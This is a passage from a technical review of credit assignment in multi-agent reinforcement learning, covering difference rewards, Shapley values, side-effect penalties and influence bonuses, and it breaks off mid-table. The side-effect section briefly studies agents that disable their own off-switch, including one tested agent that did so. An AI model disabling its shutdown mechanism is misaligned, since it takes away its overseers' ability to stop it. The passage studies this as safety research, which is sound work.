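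The evidence suggests that COMA's weakness lies more in its critic than in the counterfactual comparison. In the rover task, Dr.Reinforce worked with every team size when it had exact rewards, and problems began when a network had to estimate the missing outcomes. For a designer who has only a record of past steps, MAPPO or MAA2C is the safer starting point. A learned counterfactual is most worth adding when the team is large and rewards are frequent enough to train it well.

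Many researchers now use COMA's counterfactual baseline in other algorithms. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests it in MAPPO, and *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) adds a counterfactual advantage to a method based on QMIX. Others change what the predictor has to learn. The predictor in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) doesn't take the teammates' actual actions as input, so it has far fewer combinations to learn. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) computes a counterfactual advantage from MAPPO's critic, which is more stable than one that has to value every joint action.

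## Redundant and jointly needed agents, and the Shapley value

Even an exact counterfactual term can misrepresent who contributed, because it removes only one agent at a time. In the earlier episode with rover 3 at B, rovers 1 and 2 each had a difference reward of 0 at A, although the group would lose 10 if both were removed.

The opposite happens when agents need each other. The site worth 12 counts only if two rovers visit it together, so a rover that goes there alone gets 0. When a second rover joins it, removing either one would lose the whole 12, so each gets 12. The two rewards add up to 24, twice what the site is worth.

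These numbers are correct training signals when only one rover changes its action. Either rover at A could leave without lowering G, and either member of the pair would lower G by 12 if it dropped out and earned nothing elsewhere. But if both rovers at A act on their zeros at once and move to C, G falls from 16 to 10. Reading the numbers as shares of the result also causes problems.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe the same two problems in collective decisions. They hold an agent responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose both refuse, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. There is a responsibility gap because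 neither could have stopped the execution alone, so neither is responsible. The second problem, diffusion of responsibility, arises if two factories pollute a river and the fish die only if both do it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other.

Letting agents act in turn sometimes closes a responsibility gap. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour, but all three choose different colours. If they chose independently, nobody is responsible. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible, because she could have matched one of the men. If she chose first, both men are responsible. No order helps with the board and the governor, because neither could have saved the prisoner without the other.

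### Imaginary partners

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, tackled the lone rover's zero by adding agents instead of removing one. They place n imaginary copies of agent i next to it and divide the gain by n:

D++ᵢ(n) = [G(with n copies of agent i added) − G] / n

The agent keeps its ordinary difference reward unless adding copies of the agent would raise it. In that case, the method adds copies one at a time until the reward rises.

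A lone rover at the site worth 12 needs one copy, so it gets 12 instead of 0. If the site required three rovers, a lone rover would need two copies and get 12/2 = 6. With two real rovers there, each would need only one copy and get 12, so the reward rises before the team has achieved anything.

This can free the rovers from the earlier trap, where one rover each at A, B and C gives a G of 20 and no rover has a reason to try the new site. Under D++, rover 2 leaves C for the new site because the move raises its reward from 4 to 12. Rover 3 then leaves B to join it, raising its own reward from 6 to 12 and G to 22.

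But rover 2's first step lowered G from 20 to 16, so D++ is not aligned. If no partner ever comes, rover 2 keeps receiving 12 at a site that earns nothing. Rover 1 also has a reason to leave A, since 12 is more than 10, and if all three rovers go, G drops to 12. Copies don't help when a site needs different kinds of rover, such as one with a camera and one with a drill. D++ also doesn't help the two rovers at A, where further copies add no value.

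### Degrees of responsibility

For redundant agents, one answer is to replace the yes-or-no question with a graded one. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote mattered. Each voter then has a degree of 1/6.

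Rovers 1 and 2 each have a degree of 1/2 for the fact that site A counted, because moving one away makes the other decisive. Redundant agents therefore get some credit, but the double counting remains. Each member of the pair at the site worth 12 still has a degree of 1, and the degrees in the 6–5 vote add up to 6.

That isn't necessarily a flaw in a measure of responsibility, because two people can each be fully responsible for the same thing. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) notes that the degrees match, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility. However, the degrees can't be used as shares of a reward.

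Degrees of responsibility also assume that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame instead averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows who has the only live bullet. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a rover that goes to A with an even chance of finding another rover there has an expected degree of responsibility of 0.75 for covering the site.

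### Averaging over every team

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves both problems at once by considering every smaller team. Imagine that the agents join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the amount by which the group's value rises when it arrives. This rise is the agent's marginal contribution to the team already there. Its average over all possible orders is the agent's Shapley value:

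φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every team S that doesn't include agent i, including the empty team. |S| is the number of agents in S, n is the total number of agents, and v(S) is the value of team S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i.

Three rovers can arrive in six orders. Each rover's site is held fixed, so v(S) is the total worth of the sites that the rovers in S cover. Rover 1 adds 10 if it arrives before rover 2 and nothing if it arrives after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so rover 1's Shapley value is 5. By symmetry, rover 2's is also 5. Rover 3 adds 6 in every order, so its value is 6. The three values add up to G, which is 16.

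Shapley showed that no other rule satisfies four conditions together:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the value of the full team minus that of the empty team.
- Symmetry: two agents that would add the same amount to every team get the same value.
- Null player: an agent that never adds anything gets 0.
- Linearity: if the group's score is the sum of two scores, an agent's value is the sum of its values for each.

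Because the Shapley value is linear, the rovers' shares can be calculated one site at a time. By symmetry, the rovers at a site split its worth equally.

The measures give each agent involved the following fraction of the outcome. For the votes, "removing" a voter means switching that vote to the other candidate:

| Case | Removing one agent | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
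| Two rovers at A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two rovers at the site that needs two | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Board and governor both refuse clemency | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Voter for the winner, 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Voter for the winner, 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the calculation to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and they crash if neither stops. A car that brakes may still slide, with a probability of 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. Suppose neither brakes. If only car 1 had braked, the probability of a crash would have fallen from 1 to 0.2, and if only car 2 had braked, to 0.6. Measured one at a time, the cars' contributions are therefore 0.8 and 0.4, which add up to 1.2, more than the crash probability of 1.

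To compute the Shapley value, Mu and Najib assume that any car outside the team does its best to prevent the crash. If both cars brake, the risk of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Car 1's failure to brake raises the risk by 0.48 if car 2 brakes and by 0.8 if it doesn't, so car 1's Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a value of 0.24. The two values add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. Car 1's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work.

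Mu and Najib also claim that an agent's responsibility can't fall when the outcome is defined more broadly, as long as the broader outcome was avoidable. The two factories are a counterexample. If both pollute, factory B has a value of 1/2 for "both factories polluted". The outcome "factory A polluted" is broader, but factory B has no influence on it, so its value is 0. The proof assumes that raising every team's value raises every agent's Shapley value, but the Shapley value depends on the differences between teams' values. This error doesn't affect the division of responsibility for the crash.

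### When a fair share discourages the better move

As a training reward, the Shapley value has a serious weakness. Suppose rover 2 considers moving from A to C:

| | G | Shapley value, rover 1 | Shapley value, rover 2 | Shapley value, rover 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 2 at A | 16 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Rover 2 at C | 20 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The move raises G by 4 but lowers rover 2's Shapley value from 5 to 4, so a rover that learns from this value stays at A. Rover 1 would gain 5 from the move without doing anything. By contrast, rover 2's difference reward rises from 0 to 4, which encourages the move.

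The Shapley value has the same weakness in the bar problem. All visitors on a given night are interchangeable, so it gives each an equal share of the night's worth. This is the reward that left the agents spread evenly over seven overcrowded nights.

When agents are jointly needed, the Shapley value can fail in the opposite way, by rewarding an agent more for leaving the joint task even though G falls. Suppose there are only two rovers. Rover 1 can reach only the site worth 12 that needs two visitors, while rover 3 can go there or to site B, which is now worth 7. If both go to the first site, each has a Shapley value of 6. If rover 3 goes to B instead, its Shapley value rises to 7, but G falls from 12 to 7. The difference reward would favor staying, since rover 3 would get 12 for staying and 7 for leaving.

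Dividing the total differently can't fix this in general. Economists call rewards that add up exactly to G budget-balanced. Marden and Wierman prove in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* that no budget-balanced design can guarantee that the best joint action is a Nash equilibrium. Their *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* considers rewards that are also local and scalable, meaning roughly that one rule must work for any set of sites, using only what happens at the agent's own site.

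An example with two rovers shows why. Whatever the rule, when both are at A, one of them must receive at least 5 of the 10. On a plain where that rover can reach A or C and the other can reach only A, the best arrangement sends the first rover to C, where it gets 4. But it can get at least 5 by moving to A, so it moves, and G falls from 14 to 10. Favouring the other rover doesn't help, because the same problem then arises on a plain where the two have swapped roles.

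Marden and Wierman show that using extra information can avoid this limit. For example, suppose the rule also records who reached a site first and rewards later arrivals only for what they add. A rover that joins another at A then gets 0, so it prefers the 4 at C. The rewards still add up to G, but the same joint action can now give a rover different rewards depending on who arrived first.

The Shapley value guarantees that some equilibrium exists. Gopalakrishnan (2013) proves that, for a fixed way of scoring each site, the only division rules with this guarantee are equivalent to generalized weighted Shapley values, and also shows that Shapley values equal marginal contributions to a transformed version of the score. For the rovers, the transformed score counts a site's full worth for its first visitor, half for the second and a third for the third. A rover's Shapley value is what it adds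 to this score. With two rovers at A and one at B, the transformed score is 10 + 5 + 6 = 21, and if rover 2 moves to C, it falls to 20. Agents that learn from the Shapley value therefore improve a different score from G.

According to Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, Shapley rewards frequently lead to equilibria that are close to the best result. In the original three-site problem, the loss can never exceed half of the best score. Suppose the rovers are at an equilibrium and a site that the best arrangement would cover is empty. The rover that covers this site in the best arrangement could get the site's full worth by moving there, so its present reward must be at least that large. Since the rewards add up to G, the missed sites together can't be worth more than G, and the best score is at most 2G. The equilibrium with two rovers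 at A scores 16 out of 20, well above half.

In this problem, the difference reward has the same guarantee because its total never exceeds G. It also makes the best arrangement an equilibrium. Neither guarantee extends to sites that need two rovers. Rewards in a simulation are only numbers, so there is little reason to require that they add up to G. Exact division matters more when someone has to divide a real sum or explain a result afterward.

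### Too many teams

The Shapley value also takes far more computation than the difference reward, which requires G only for the full team and for each team with one agent missing. The Shapley value requires G for every possible team. Three rovers can form 8 teams, counting the empty one. Twenty agents can form 1,048,576, and the 168 agents in the bar can form about 3.7 × 10⁵⁰. If chance affects the outcome, estimating G for each team also takes many runs.

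The usual shortcut is to sample random orders and average the agent's marginal contributions. If the sampler instead picks every team with equal probability, the average approaches the Banzhaf value, a related measure that *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control* also considers. Banzhaf values need not add up to the total. At a site that requires three rovers, each rover's Shapley value is 1/3 of the site's worth, but its Banzhaf value is 1/4.

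Sampling also brings back noise. In a random order, rover 1's contribution at A is either 10 or 0. An average of five samples has a standard error of about 2.2 around the true value of 5, and reducing that to 0.16 takes 1,000 samples. In training, these errors can average out over many updates, so a few samples may be enough.

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses long-run action values, Q, in place of immediate rewards. Learning a separate Q for each team and subtracting one from another would be unstable, so a network predicts the agent's marginal contribution directly. Its inputs are the state and the actions of all agents, with zeros replacing the actions of those that come after the agent in a random order. The agent's Shapley value is the average prediction over the sampled orders. During training, the agents' values must add up to the observed reward plus the sum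 of their discounted values at the next step.

This target fixes only the sum. If the full team earns 16, a split of 5, 5 and 6 fits the target as well as 16, 0 and 0, so a single target can't show which split is right. Wang's thesis, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, later acknowledged a problem with approximating marginal contributions directly and proposed another algorithm to address it.

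Wang and colleagues tested the original method on cars crossing road junctions without communicating. The percentages of episodes without a collision were:

| Version | Maximum number of cars | COMA | MADDPG | Shapley Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Medium | 10 | 82.5 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| Hard | 20 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 87.0 |

MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, which takes all agents' actions as input. The Shapley method beat the next best method by less than two points in the two harder versions, using only one sampled order at a time. In a simpler task, where three agents had to cover three targets, sampling more orders sped up learning but hardly changed the final result.

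As evidence that the credit was fair, Wang and colleagues also report that it correlated with how close a predator was to its prey, at 0.32 against 0.13 for COMA. This is weak evidence, because a predator can be close without contributing. The group's reward in that task depended on the distance from the prey to the nearest predator, so a second predator just behind the first added nothing at that moment.

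Their theoretical argument has a larger gap. They claim that the group reaches its best result if each agent maximizes its own Shapley value, provided that two separate teams never do worse by merging. Redundant rovers break this condition because one alone can earn 10, but two together can earn at most 16. The pair with a choice between 12 together and 7 alone satisfies the condition, yet rover 3 still leaves. The derivation replaces the maximum of the sum with the sum of each agent's separate maximum, which ignores how one agent's move affects another's share.

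*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) computes marginal contributions from a central critic instead of learning them. The method trains the critic on the full team and represents absent agents by replacing their actions with a default, a vector of zeros. An agent's marginal contribution to a team is the change in the critic's estimate when the agent's real action replaces the default. At each step, the method averages this change over five randomly chosen teams per agent, and each agent's own network learns to predict the result. Li and colleagues concede that using so few samples slightly violates efficiency and symmetry.

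They tested the method in StarCraft II battles with two kinds of ground unit, stalkers and zealots. The average percentages of battles won on the three harder maps were:

| Battle | COMA | QMIX | QPD | Shapley Q-value | Shapley counterfactual credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 3 | 67 | 80 | 1 | 90 |
| The same, with a sixth enemy zealot | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
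| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots and a colossus on each side | 15 | 90 | 72 | 2 | 60 |

The fairest comparison is with QPD, because it uses the same critic and differs mainly in how it divides credit. The Shapley method won more often than QPD in two battles and less often in the third. Li and colleagues attribute this to the first two battles depending on cooperation, such as zealots shielding stalkers, while in the third every unit mainly has to learn to attack the colossus first. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

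Li and colleagues also compared their method with a version that removed one agent at a time. Averaging over teams helped in battles with three or eight marines on each side, but gave no advantage with two stalkers and three zealots. Averaging also made the results steadier from run to run. These were all easy maps on which most methods already won nearly every battle. They didn't run this comparison on the hard maps, so it is unclear how much of the gain on those maps came from the Shapley value.

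Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, combine the Shapley value with a shared reward. In their theoretical scheme, the agents split half of the group's value equally and divide the other half by Shapley value. Rover 2 then gets 16/6 + 5/2 = 5.17 at A and 20/6 + 4/2 = 5.33 at C, so the better move now brings a slightly higher reward. But the agents' rewards still add up to G, so Marden and Wierman's limit applies to this scheme too. If C were worth 3 instead of 4, rover 2 would get 5.17 at A and only 4.67 at C, although moving to C would still raise G by 3.

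Ding and colleagues report that their method got the best results on all 21 of their tasks, which include simulated robots whose joints are separate agents and pairs of robot hands that throw and catch objects. They ran each method five times. On three tasks they also tested the shared value and the Shapley values separately, and each did worse alone than the combination. This supports using the Shapley value as an addition to the shared reward. The rover example also suggests this, since the shared part restores some of the alignment that the Shapley value lacks.

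Those tasks involve continuous movements. *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control* warns that in such tasks a critic's estimates for partial teams can be highly inaccurate. Sampling more teams reduces the random error in the average, but it can't correct the errors of a critic that was never trained on partial teams.

### The sixth harvester

After training, the Shapley value can show which agents matter, and its lack of alignment does no harm. *Collective eXplainable AI* applied it to trained teams by running new episodes with some agents absent. For each agent, it sampled 1,000 teams and ran each once with the agent and once without.

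The first test used three predators chasing one prey, where computing exact Shapley values was also feasible. When all the predators had the same speed, the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average. When their speeds were 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the fastest had the highest Shapley value and the slowest had a value near zero. Ranking the predators by how often they caught the prey gave the same order. For the two faster predators, the average error was 8%.

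The second test was Harvest, a game in which agents collect apples from trees that stop producing if picked bare. Six agents had learned to play it together. Five had roughly equal Shapley values, but the sixth had a value close to zero. It wandered without harvesting and sometimes bumped into the edge of the map. When the researchers removed it, the group's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values hardly changed.

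Removing only Agent 5 from the full team would not have shown that it was useless. Removing rover 2 from A also leaves G unchanged, but rover 2's Shapley value is 5 because it would be valuable in a team without rover 1. Agent 5, by contrast, added almost nothing on average over the sampled teams. An operator who relied on single removals might retire both rovers at A and lose A's value of 10.

The researchers suggest that training only five agents might have been enough. They didn't test this, since they removed Agent 5 after training all six together. A new team of five might divide the work differently, and one of those agents might end up idle too.

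The size of the contributions depended heavily on how the study represented an absent agent. The study left the agent motionless, gave it random actions, or gave it the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. All three methods gave a coherent picture of how the agents compared, but the values with motionless agents differed from the others by an average of 73 reward units, while the two moving replacements differed from each other by only about 20. If five agents share about 450, each contributes about 90, so a difference of 73 is most of an agent's contribution.

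According to the study, moving replacements can strip trees or hit the edge of the map, which lowers the Shapley values, so it prefers motionless ones. But exact Shapley values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward with only replacements present. Replacements that only did harm would lower the second reward and so raise the total. More likely, the moving replacements also picked some apples, which left less for the real agents to add.

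For a five-agent team, taking 1,000 samples per agent required 10,000 episodes and about ten hours on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. Running every possible team 1,000 times would have required 32,000 episodes. With 20 agents, sampling would require 40,000 episodes, and running every possible team would require more than a billion. The sampled result is still an average over many episodes, so it can't show which agent was responsible for what happened in a particular run.

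## Comparing states and behaviour instead of rewards

The researchers could identify the idle harvester because the game's reward measures how well the group is doing. In other tasks, the reward may come too rarely to learn from, or it may leave out things the designer cares about. Some measures therefore compare the state of the world with and without the agent, or what the other agents do in response to it.

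### A distance has no sign

A state comparison measures the distance between the actual state and the state that would have followed without the agent:

impact = ½ ‖φ(s) − φ(s₋ᵢ)‖²

Here s is the actual state, s₋ᵢ is the state without agent i, and φ turns a state into a list of numbers. The squared term is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi, 2023) tested this measure in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river.

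Suppose the river would have 30 tiles of waste without a certain agent. If the agent clears ten tiles, 20 remain, and if it dumps ten more, there are 40. Its impact is ½ × 10² = 50 in both cases. Telling them apart requires assigning values to the states. If each tile of waste is worth −1, clearing ten scores +10 and dumping ten scores −10. If the value is G, the score is the difference reward. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) also uses the sign of this reward to tell improvement from damage.

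The impact also depends on how φ describes the state. In the episode with rovers 1 and 2 at A and rover 3 at B, if φ lists the number of rovers at each site, removing any rover changes one entry by 1, so all three have an impact of 0.5. If φ lists only which sites have a rover, rovers 1 and 2 each have an impact of 0 and rover 3 still has 0.5. Neither list includes what the sites are worth.

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi account for value by multiplying each teammate's impact, scaled to between 0 and 1, by the reward that teammate has recently earned. An agent loses some of its own reward if it has earned more than this product. For example, if the agent and a teammate have both earned 10 and the teammate's impact is 0.2, the agent loses reward because its 10 is more than the product of 2. But the product is 0 for a cleaner that has picked no apples, however much waste it cleared, just as it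 is for an agent that did nothing.

In Cleanup, groups of five agents trained this way scored 663.2 on average, versus 431.7 for groups whose agents compared rewards (inequity aversion) and 484.4 for groups whose agents learned only from their own apples. In one trained group, a single agent cleaned the river and picked apples on its way back, so its product didn't stay at 0. In Harvest, agents using the A3C algorithm scored 685.5 with the method and 622.2 without it, but the method made almost no difference with PPO.

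### Penalties for changing the world

The missing sign does less harm when the aim is to discourage side effects. An agent that has to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because its reward doesn't mention vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for changing the world:

reward − β × d(s, s′)

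Here s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state s deviates from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. A suitable β deters an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps while still letting it break eggs to make an omelette.

A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But then breaking one vase brings the maximum penalty, and so does breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how many options the agent has lost:

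d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x, and R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can still get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In another version, R shrinks as the number of steps needed grows. If there are ten states, an action that makes six of them unreachable has a penalty of 0.6.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalises this to attainable utility preservation. The method gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any action that changes how much reward it could obtain under each of them, compared with doing nothing. The extra functions can be random. In one test, five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner.

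This penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch can get more reward under almost any reward function, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses the absolute change, to avoid giving agents an incentive to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting both can also discourage desirable changes.

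### Three baselines and what they encourage

The baseline defines what these penalties mean by the agent's absence, and each choice creates its own incentive:

| Baseline | What the agent gains by doing |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Preventing changes that others make |
| No action from the start | Undoing its own good effects |
| No action for one step | Harm that shows up later |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state baseline with a sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nothing can restore the starting state. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

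A baseline in which the agent never acts removes this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. But suppose a vase is on the belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty were 1 per step for 15 steps, the agent would lose 15 by leaving the vase off the belt. It could avoid most of this penalty by collecting its 50 and then putting the vase back on the belt.

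The one-step baseline penalizes the agent for the rescue only once, so the agent has no reason to undo it. But this baseline misses delayed effects, as the one-step differences did at the river. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the baseline for those later steps already has the vase on the belt, so the agent gets no penalty when it breaks.

The remedy is to simulate what happens next from both states if the agent stays idle. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only extra reward function gives 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and disabling it one step later is worth 249, so the simple comparison gives a penalty of only 1. If the agent stays idle, it is switched off, and comparing against that outcome gives a penalty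 of 250.

Even then, inaction isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the agent's behaviour is compared with that crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

They tested these baselines in small gridworlds, with 20 runs each. With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility led agents to take the sushi off the belt. With the baseline of never acting, most versions put the vase back. With the one-step baseline and simulation, agents made neither mistake.

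Turner and colleagues got similar results. Their full method passed all five of their tests, but it failed at least one whenever they changed the baseline or counted only losses. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five with the same baseline and absolute changes. The choice of baseline therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two distances. But the test worlds were tiny, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. A version of attainable utility preservation without such a model disabled its off-switch.

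### Counting the effects on others

These penalties protect the agent's own options, which may not be the ones that matter. If an agent takes the only key to a shared workshop, it can still get in, but nobody else can.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add the other agents' rewards to the agent's own, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". In one experiment, two agents each needed the same key to make a box. The second followed a fixed rule, and the first learned what to do with the key:

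| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so a coefficient just above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. If the coefficient is above 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first agent to the second without raising the total.

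Another version counts only harm, so the agent gains nothing by making others better off than they were at the start. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) applies the approach to a robot chef that shares a kitchen with students who will cook after it.

Using other agents' rewards again distinguishes benefit from harm, much as a tax on harm would, but the designer must know those rewards and how to compare them. Giving one agent a large coefficient can also hurt another. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, a very high coefficient for a gardener led the acting agent to build a fence around the garden, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

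Sometimes agents cause harm only in combination. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor may not get in anyone's way, but several at once block human workers. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) divide the penalty among the robots based on how much smaller it could have been if each robot alone had carried a different load, with everything else the same.

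The formula also adds half of the largest possible penalty to every robot's score before it divides the blame. Suppose the largest possible penalty is 10 and the current one is 6. Robot 1 could have reduced it to 2, while robot 2 couldn't have changed it. Their scores are then 7 and 5, so robot 1 gets 3.5 of the penalty and robot 2 gets 2.5, over 40% of the total, even though it had no way to reduce it.

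The method still worked well with two real robots on a delivery task. They spent 10% of the time in states with side effects, compared with 40% for robots that ignored side effects, 39% for a version of the difference reward and 47% for an adapted version of Alamdari and colleagues' method. Part of the gap may come from an extra learning step that predicted penalties in new situations, which the rival methods lacked. But in simulations, it outperformed those methods even without that step.

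### Rewarding influence on teammates

Instead of asking how an agent changed the world, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask how it changed what its teammates did. They give agent k a bonus for its influence on each teammate j:

influence = KL[ p(a_j | a_k) ‖ Σ p(a_j | a′) p(a′) ]

Both distributions describe the teammate's actions in the same situation. The first gives the probability of each action given what agent k actually did. The second averages the teammate's action probabilities over every action agent k could have taken, weighted by how likely agent k was to take it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

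Suppose rover 3 reaches a narrow pass first and blocks it half the time. If the pass is open, rover 1 goes to A and rover 2 goes to B. If it is blocked, both go to C. On average, each teammate goes to C with probability 0.5. When rover 3 blocks the pass, that probability becomes 1, so its influence on each teammate is ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, or 1.39 in total.

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the bonus on groups of five agents. They report the average group reward over five runs, using the best settings they found for each version:

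| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C without a bonus | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion, from earlier work | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using teammates' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of teammates | 392 | 588 |

These results were impressive in 2018, especially because the agents didn't have to see one another's rewards, as agents with inequity aversion did. In one Cleanup group, an agent with the bonus moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so its teammates could tell from its movement that there were apples in places they couldn't see.

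Later results were less favourable. When Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi tested the influence bonus in 2023, it raised the score in Cleanup from 484.4 to 554.2 but lowered it in Harvest from 622.2 to 475.5. The Harvest test had only four agents and five runs, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but the benefit clearly depends on the setup. *SocialJax* (2025), a newer collection of similar games, reports that in every game agents needed to share some of their rewards to get good results.

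### An agent that gets in everyone's way

Jaques and colleagues suggest that coordination may require influence, since two agents moving an object together must respond to each other. But influence doesn't necessarily indicate cooperation. Rover 3 has an influence of 1.39 whether it blocks the pass or leaves it open, although G is 4 when it blocks the pass and 16 when it leaves it open.

The bonus can even favour unpredictable obstruction. If rover 3 always blocks the pass or always leaves it open, its teammates do the same thing every time, so its influence is 0. If it blocks the pass one time in ten, its influence on each teammate is 2.30 when it does and 0.11 when it doesn't. Its average influence is highest when it blocks the pass half the time, so a rover that learned only from this bonus would learn to choose between the two at random with equal probability.

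Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might influence others in uncooperative ways. In one of their tests, an agent could let another out of a box. It did so in 88% of episodes with the bonus and never without it. But freeing the trapped agent was also the obvious way to influence it, so the test couldn't show whether the first agent would have chosen helpful influence over harmful influence.

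Their best defence is that a listener that learns only from its own reward can ignore useless messages, so a speaker should gain influence only by being informative. In their experiments, agents that were more open to influence through messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This defence doesn't extend to a blocked pass, because other agents can't ignore it.

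An agent can also help by having very little influence. In some Harvest runs, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the group's reward was very high because the trees had to supply one fewer agent. Jaques and colleagues left these runs out of their results.

A measure based on the change in reward still has this problem if it ignores the direction of the change. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) rank each agent in a trained team by how much the team's reward would change if that agent acted at random. Testing every combination of agents would take too long, so they train a second set of learners to decide, at each step, whose actions to randomise. These learners get a bonus for every agent they randomise, but must also keep the team's total reward close to its original level. The agents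 they randomise least often count as the most important.

Across seven tasks, Chen and colleagues found that randomising the top-ranked agent changed the reward by 11% to 118% more than randomising the agents that rival methods ranked highest. When they added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations, the team's average reward fell in all seven tasks. It rose in all seven when they replaced some of the agent's actions with ones from successful episodes, so the important agents in these trained teams were mostly useful.

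The ranking could mislead in a team with a saboteur. Under this definition, an agent is equally important whether randomising its actions would raise the reward by 10 or lower it by 10. Randomising one agent of each kind together might leave the total reward unchanged, and both would then seem unimportant.

To compare the measures, suppose that in one world the pass is open and rover 3 blocks it, and in another a rockfall has closed the pass and rover 3 clears it. In both worlds, rover 3 does this half the time:

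| Measure | Blocks the open pass | Clears the closed pass |
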